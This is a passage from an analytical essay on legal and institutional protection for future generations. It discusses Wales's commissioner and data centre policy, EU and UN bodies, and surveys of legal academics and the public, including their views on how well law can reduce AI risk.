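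Wales has good reason to worry about that impact. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026), a briefing from the Welsh parliament's research service, puts the country's data centre capacity in 2024 at 154 megawatts and lists five developments that would together reach about 1,450 megawatts. AI chips run hot, so operators increasingly cool them with liquid, which can add to the demand for water. Welsh planning policy doesn't explicitly mention data centres, unlike the policies of England and Scotland.

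The Welsh Government does not appear to have answered Walker by early December. About a week before his call, it had "called in" a huge data centre planned for Cardiff, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet (Shipton, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*, 2026). Ministers, not councillors, will therefore decide the application. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already rejected a moratorium in September, arguing that the centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*, 2026).

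Walker could ask the Welsh Government for a pause because planning is a devolved power. The dangers of AI models are mostly outside that government's powers, because the Government of Wales Act 2006 reserves national security, product safety and internet services to the UK Parliament. The AI Growth Zones, two of which are in Wales, are a UK Government scheme to speed up the building of AI infrastructure.

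The office's other work on AI is similarly local. Its 2023–2030 strategy makes AI and digital technology an area of focus. The extract in Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024) covers a skills gap, missing infrastructure and data, and the almost one in five people in Wales who lack basic digital skills. It also calls for the use of AI to support human rights, well-being and fairness. The 2025–26 annual report has a three-page chapter called "AI & the Future", but Walker's summary of the year gives a full paragraph to food policy and doesn't mention AI.

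These are reasonable priorities for an office that supervises councils and health boards. A section 20 review could usefully examine how those bodies buy and use AI, but it could not require a company in California to test a model before releasing it.

### The EU commissioner and the UN Declaration

The European Union has more power over AI companies than Wales does, and since 2024 one of its commissioners has had responsibility for intergenerational fairness. This commissioner belongs to the EU's executive, which decides collectively on proposals, and so has a vote on proposed AI legislation, which the Welsh commissioner does not. But the AI Act became law before the post existed, and another commissioner oversees its enforcement. It is unclear whether the post has changed any decision on AI or another catastrophic risk.

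UN member states adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Averchenkova and colleagues see it mainly as an opening for people who want to create new institutions, and report that a California county has endorsed it and plans to appoint a local representative. The UN has acted on AI through a separate text adopted the same day, the Global Digital Compact, which led the General Assembly to set up an international scientific panel on AI in 2025. That panel would probably exist even without the Declaration.

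A specialised body may suit AI better than a general commissioner. Averchenkova and colleagues find that expert climate advisers established by law, such as the UK's Climate Change Committee, have brought long-term thinking into climate policy and some related areas. The nearest British equivalent for AI is the AI Security Institute. It grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million, more than 50 times the Welsh commissioner's largest annual budget. The institute can test models itself, while a commissioner's office would have to rely on tests by others.

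Other ministers may ignore a specialised body that reports to only one of them. One interviewee complained that a climate commission reports to the climate or environment minister "and nobody else sees it as their business". A future generations commissioner could help by publicly asking the rest of the government why it had not acted on the testers' findings.

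## Do legal scholars and the public support legal protection for future generations?

People close to the Welsh commissioner considered cross-party backing the office's best protection. Politicians are more likely to give that backing if voters and lawyers already support legal protection for future generations. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, who co-wrote the 2021 research agenda, studied whether they do. They released *Protecting Future Generations*, a survey of 516 legal academics, in 2021 and revised it in 2022. They also surveyed 1,061 US adults. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), they went so far as to call legal longtermism "not merely an esoteric philosophy but rather a democratic mandate."

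### How much protection legal academics want

The academics worked at leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world. Riley Harris, who summarised the paper for the EA Forum, reports that 88.6% were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal, which leaves only about 100 moderates and conservatives. Martínez and Winter found that liberals and conservatives gave similar answers. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because the results exaggerate the profession's enthusiasm if academics who already cared about the far future were more likely to fill in the questionnaire.

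In the main part of the survey, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and then how much it should. The groups included animals, the environment, AI and people outside the jurisdiction. Winter said on the podcast Hear This Idea that the survey also divided humans into those living now, within 25 years, 25 to 100 years from now, and more than 100 years from now.

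The academics wanted about three times as much protection for people living more than 100 years from now as they thought the law provides, a larger gap than for any other group. They also wanted more protection for living people, and they still wanted the living to be better protected than future people. For example, a respondent who scored current protection at 60 for the living and 20 for the far future would, if she followed the general pattern, want about 60 for the far future and more than 60 for the living. Winter interpreted this to mean that legal academics do discount the future, but much less steeply than they think the law does.

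They were also surprisingly open to lawsuits on behalf of future generations. Martínez and Winter asked whether existing law offers a reasonable basis for giving each group standing in at least some cases. According to the Environmental Law Institute's review of the survey, 99% said yes for people inside the jurisdiction, 90% for people outside it, 74% for the environment and 59% for animals. The figure was 68% for people living up to 100 years from now and 51% for people living after that. Many of today's children will still be alive in 80 years, so the 68% may partly reflect sympathy for people who are already alive.

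Courts have almost never granted future generations standing. Harris suggests that there may be equally strong arguments against standing, or that judges may be getting the law wrong. Another explanation is that an argument with a reasonable legal basis is only one that a lawyer can credibly make, and many such arguments fail. The Environmental Law Institute's review relies on these answers to predict that such lawsuits will increasingly succeed. That seems too optimistic, because most of the respondents teach law and don't decide cases.

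Martínez and Winter then asked the academics to assess five things a constitution could do for future generations. It could forbid discrimination against them, give them standing, set up a commission to protect them, make their protection an explicit goal of the state, or reserve 1% of GDP for safeguarding humanity against existential risks. The academics rated the spending rule and standing as the most promising, although Harris notes that the differences were small.

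The spending rule is the only one of the five that specifies an amount, 1% of GDP, which is roughly $300 billion a year in the United States. The academics judged how well the rule would protect people, not whether they would agree to pay for it. A government may also never spend what its constitution requires. Winter told Hear This Idea that Nigeria and South Sudan had written funds into their constitutions but never created them.

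### Can law reach a thousand years ahead?

Martínez and Winter also asked legal academics whether law has feasible, predictable ways to influence the distant future. 
For the future at least 100 years away, 74.5% agreed that it does. For at least 1,000 years away, 40.9% agreed, which was still more than disagreed. The academics then answered the same questions about separate areas of law, and the results are in the Environmental Law Institute's review.

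| Area | Agreed for 100+ years | Agreed for 1,000+ years |
|---|---|---|
| Law in general | 74.5% | 40.9% |
| Environmental law | 86% | 55% |
| Constitutional law | 82% | 43% |
| Property law | 78% | 44% |
| International law | 77% | 47% |
| Tort law | 73% | 33% |
| Administrative law | 72% | 37% |
| Contract law | 64% | 33% |
| Criminal law | 63% | 32% |

These answers contradict each other. Environmental law is part of law, so anyone who thinks it can influence the world 1,000 years from now must think that law can. Yet 55% agreed that environmental law could do this and only 40.9% agreed that law in general could. Constitutional, property and international law also scored above law in general over both time spans, though some of those gaps are small enough to be noise.

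Winter said that he and Martínez suspected this result reflected a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific claim more likely than a general claim that it implies. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave higher odds to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake makes the flood easier to picture. Similarly, "environmental law" brings to mind specific examples, such as protected forests and banned pesticides, more readily than "law" does.

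The fallacy explains why the two answers differ but doesn't show which to believe. Harris takes the higher figure as a hint that academics underrate law when the question is abstract. But thinking about forests could just as well have made them overconfident.

These are opinions about something nobody has observed. Legal academics know how courts read a statute, but they get no feedback on predictions about the next century or beyond. They may also be partial to their own tools. About 73% of those surveyed at least somewhat agreed that legal methods are among the most predictable and feasible ways of helping people more than a century ahead. Martínez and Winter acknowledge the doubt about expertise and suggest surveying forecasters as well.

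Longtermists have their own reasons to hesitate. They worry that an action's effects will fade with time ("washing out") and that we can't tell whether its distant effects will be good or bad ("cluelessness"). Harris points out that Roman law still influences many legal systems, but that the average constitution lasts about 17 years. Even Roman law's lasting influence was not predictable, since the jurists who compiled it for the emperor Justinian could not have foreseen that German courts would still be applying versions of it in the nineteenth century.

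In a comment on Martínez and Winter's article, a reader using the name Pyrrhon von Elis objected that lawmakers can't foresee what a rule will do in a system as complex as the climate, so they can't define what would violate it and end up with mission statements such as Article 20a of the German Basic Law. The reader also argued that a law written to protect the people of 2200 has to assume they will care about the same things as people today, even though opinions on subjects such as homosexuality and drugs have already shifted a great deal.

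The first point is overstated, because the German court did enforce Article 20a, although it had a measurable climate target to work from and a court dealing with AI would not. The second point is a strong objection to laws that try to settle how later generations should live, but a weak one to laws that keep them alive, because people must exist to act on any values.

The question about 1,000 years may be the wrong one for catastrophic risk, because a safety rule that prevented human extinction in the 2030s would affect the year 3000 even if parliament repealed it in 2040. Lawmakers would only have to predict whether the rule lowers the risk while it is in force, which is itself difficult.

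### Less confidence about AI

Martínez and Winter asked the academics whether law has predictable, feasible ways of influencing the future more than 100 years ahead in seven problem areas. Agreement was highest for climate change, at 84%, followed by animal welfare at 78% and space governance and global poverty at 74% each. It was lower for the dangers that worry longtermists most, with nuclear war at 66%, synthetic biology at 65% and AI at 56%.

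Winter's explanation was that people know far more about cutting emissions than about solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. Familiarity with the law probably mattered too. An academic answering in 2021 could think of dozens of climate statutes and lawsuits, whereas the EU's AI Act was only a proposal and ChatGPT did not exist. Nobody appears to have asked lawyers again since. Their confidence may have risen because there is now an AI statute to study, or fallen because the technology has developed faster than the statute.

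Even the 56% includes people who only somewhat agreed that workable mechanisms exist. Respondents could agree and still expect governments never to use them.

### What the public wants

Martínez and Winter report that both the US adults and the academics wanted the law to protect people in the far future roughly two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did, and that conservative and liberal adults showed the same pattern. The adults' support for standing varied by group, and only about a third would give it to AI systems that can feel pleasure or pain, fewer than for any other group in the survey.

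*Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) extends this work to 2,938 people in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants widely supported increasing legal protection for future people and granting standing and legal personhood (the capacity to hold rights) to at least some of them. In some but not all scenarios about national and international lawmaking, they even put the interests of future people ahead of those of present people. These choices are better evidence than the ratings because favouring one group meant disappointing the other, but they were hypothetical, so participants did not face consequences such as higher taxes.

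Support for a principle may not extend to the institutions that would carry it out. In *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, Fairbrother (2024) asked 1,000 people in each of six countries (Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States) about ten proposals. A publicly funded expert council was the most popular everywhere except the United States, where it ranked fourth. Letting people sue the government on behalf of future generations ranked second or third in four countries, and lower in the United States and Sweden. Fairbrother doesn't list an ombudsperson among the more popular proposals. Respondents may have liked it less because he warned in its description that the office could not force the government to change its actions.

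Most respondents believed that the proposal they liked best would influence decisions, though Swedes were the most doubtful. People who trusted existing institutions were more supportive of new ones. Left-wing respondents were clearly more supportive than right-wing respondents only in Sweden. In the United States, the right was more supportive, possibly because American conservatives often describe public debt as a burden on future generations. Comparisons between countries are rough because the respondents came from paid online panels, and those in India and Nigeria were disproportionately young, urban and well educated.

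Americans also seem to underestimate how much other Americans care about future generations. Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos, writing in The Conversation (2026), describe two surveys with 1,000 respondents in total. One group said that government should take into account people living about 17 generations ahead, or 425 years. The other group guessed that the average American would say about 13 generations. People who wrongly think their view is unusual may keep quiet about it, which would make support look weaker to politicians than it is.

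The mismatch is more trustworthy than the exact numbers of generations. To measure moral concern, Law and Syropoulos showed participants a list of 50 future generations, and the average answer was 28. The length of the list may have suggested an answer near the middle. Such answers are also easy to shift. In five studies of 3,876 Americans, Law and Syropoulos (2025) extended participants' concern further into the future by drawing attention to the connections between people across time.

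### Support when it costs something

On Martínez and Winter's scale, respondents could raise the protection of future people, animals, foreigners or living people without lowering it for any other group, and the academics wanted more protection for all of them. The ratings therefore show how much protection respondents would like each group to have, more than how they would trade one group's protection against another's.

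Fairbrother had some respondents read a note saying that better representation of future generations would probably mean paying more. Others read about catastrophic risks, the sacrifices of earlier generations, or climate change. None of the notes had a detectable effect on support. Fairbrother concedes that the notes may have been too weak, and reading about paying more is certainly different from actually having to pay.

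However, his respondents rejected a proposal to make future generations pay for programmes that mostly benefit them, which would have spared today's taxpayers. It was among the two least popular proposals in every country.

In the first of six studies in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024), 246 people in the United States chose repeatedly between saving one living person for certain and taking a chance, from 0 to 100%, of saving ten people in 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years. If every life counts equally, any chance above 10% favours the ten, because a 10% chance of saving ten lives is worth one life in expectation. In the paper's hypothetical example, a participant who switches to the future lives at 75% values each of them at about 13% of a present life, since a 75% chance of saving ten lives is worth 7.5 in expectation. Participants in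 the study required a higher chance of success the further in the future the ten people were.

Later experiments in the series suggested that doubt about whether help will work reduces people's concern for the future, rather than being an excuse they invent for not caring. This fits Fairbrother's finding about trust. It also suggests that support for laws to reduce AI risk will depend on whether people expect them to work, and AI is the area where legal academics were least confident.

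*Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* (2026) seems at first to contradict Martínez and Winter. Across 15 studies, people consistently showed less moral concern for future generations than for present-day groups they already care little about, including human outgroups and nonhuman ones. This held whether concern was unlimited or had to be divided between groups, and even among people who care deeply about future generations. The paper attributes the result to psychological distance, not to a belief that concern is scarce.

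Yet both findings can be true, because Martínez and Winter's main result is a gap between what the law does and what people think it should do, and a group can have the largest gap while still ranking last. Suppose someone thinks the law gives people in the far future 10 points of protection and should give them 30, and that it gives animals 25 and should give them 40. The gap is wider for future people, but animals still rank higher. On standing, the academics also scored people living more than 100 years from now below both animals and the environment, although that question was about existing law and not moral worth.

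The main conflict is over the word "mandate". Voters give a government a mandate by choosing its programme over another. Someone who wants to triple the legal protection of the far future, but cares even more about living strangers and animals, may well vote for a candidate who would spend money on those groups instead.

Martínez and Winter say that people accept the principles "at least on an abstract level" and that the task now is to turn them into policy. They also list biases that distort judgement about the long term, such as scope insensitivity, the failure to care proportionately more about a larger problem, and they want laws designed to account for these biases. But the same biases could affect a quick rating from 0 to 100. People who like the idea of an expert council for the future might change their minds if it recommended delaying an AI system that could diagnose their mother's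 cancer.
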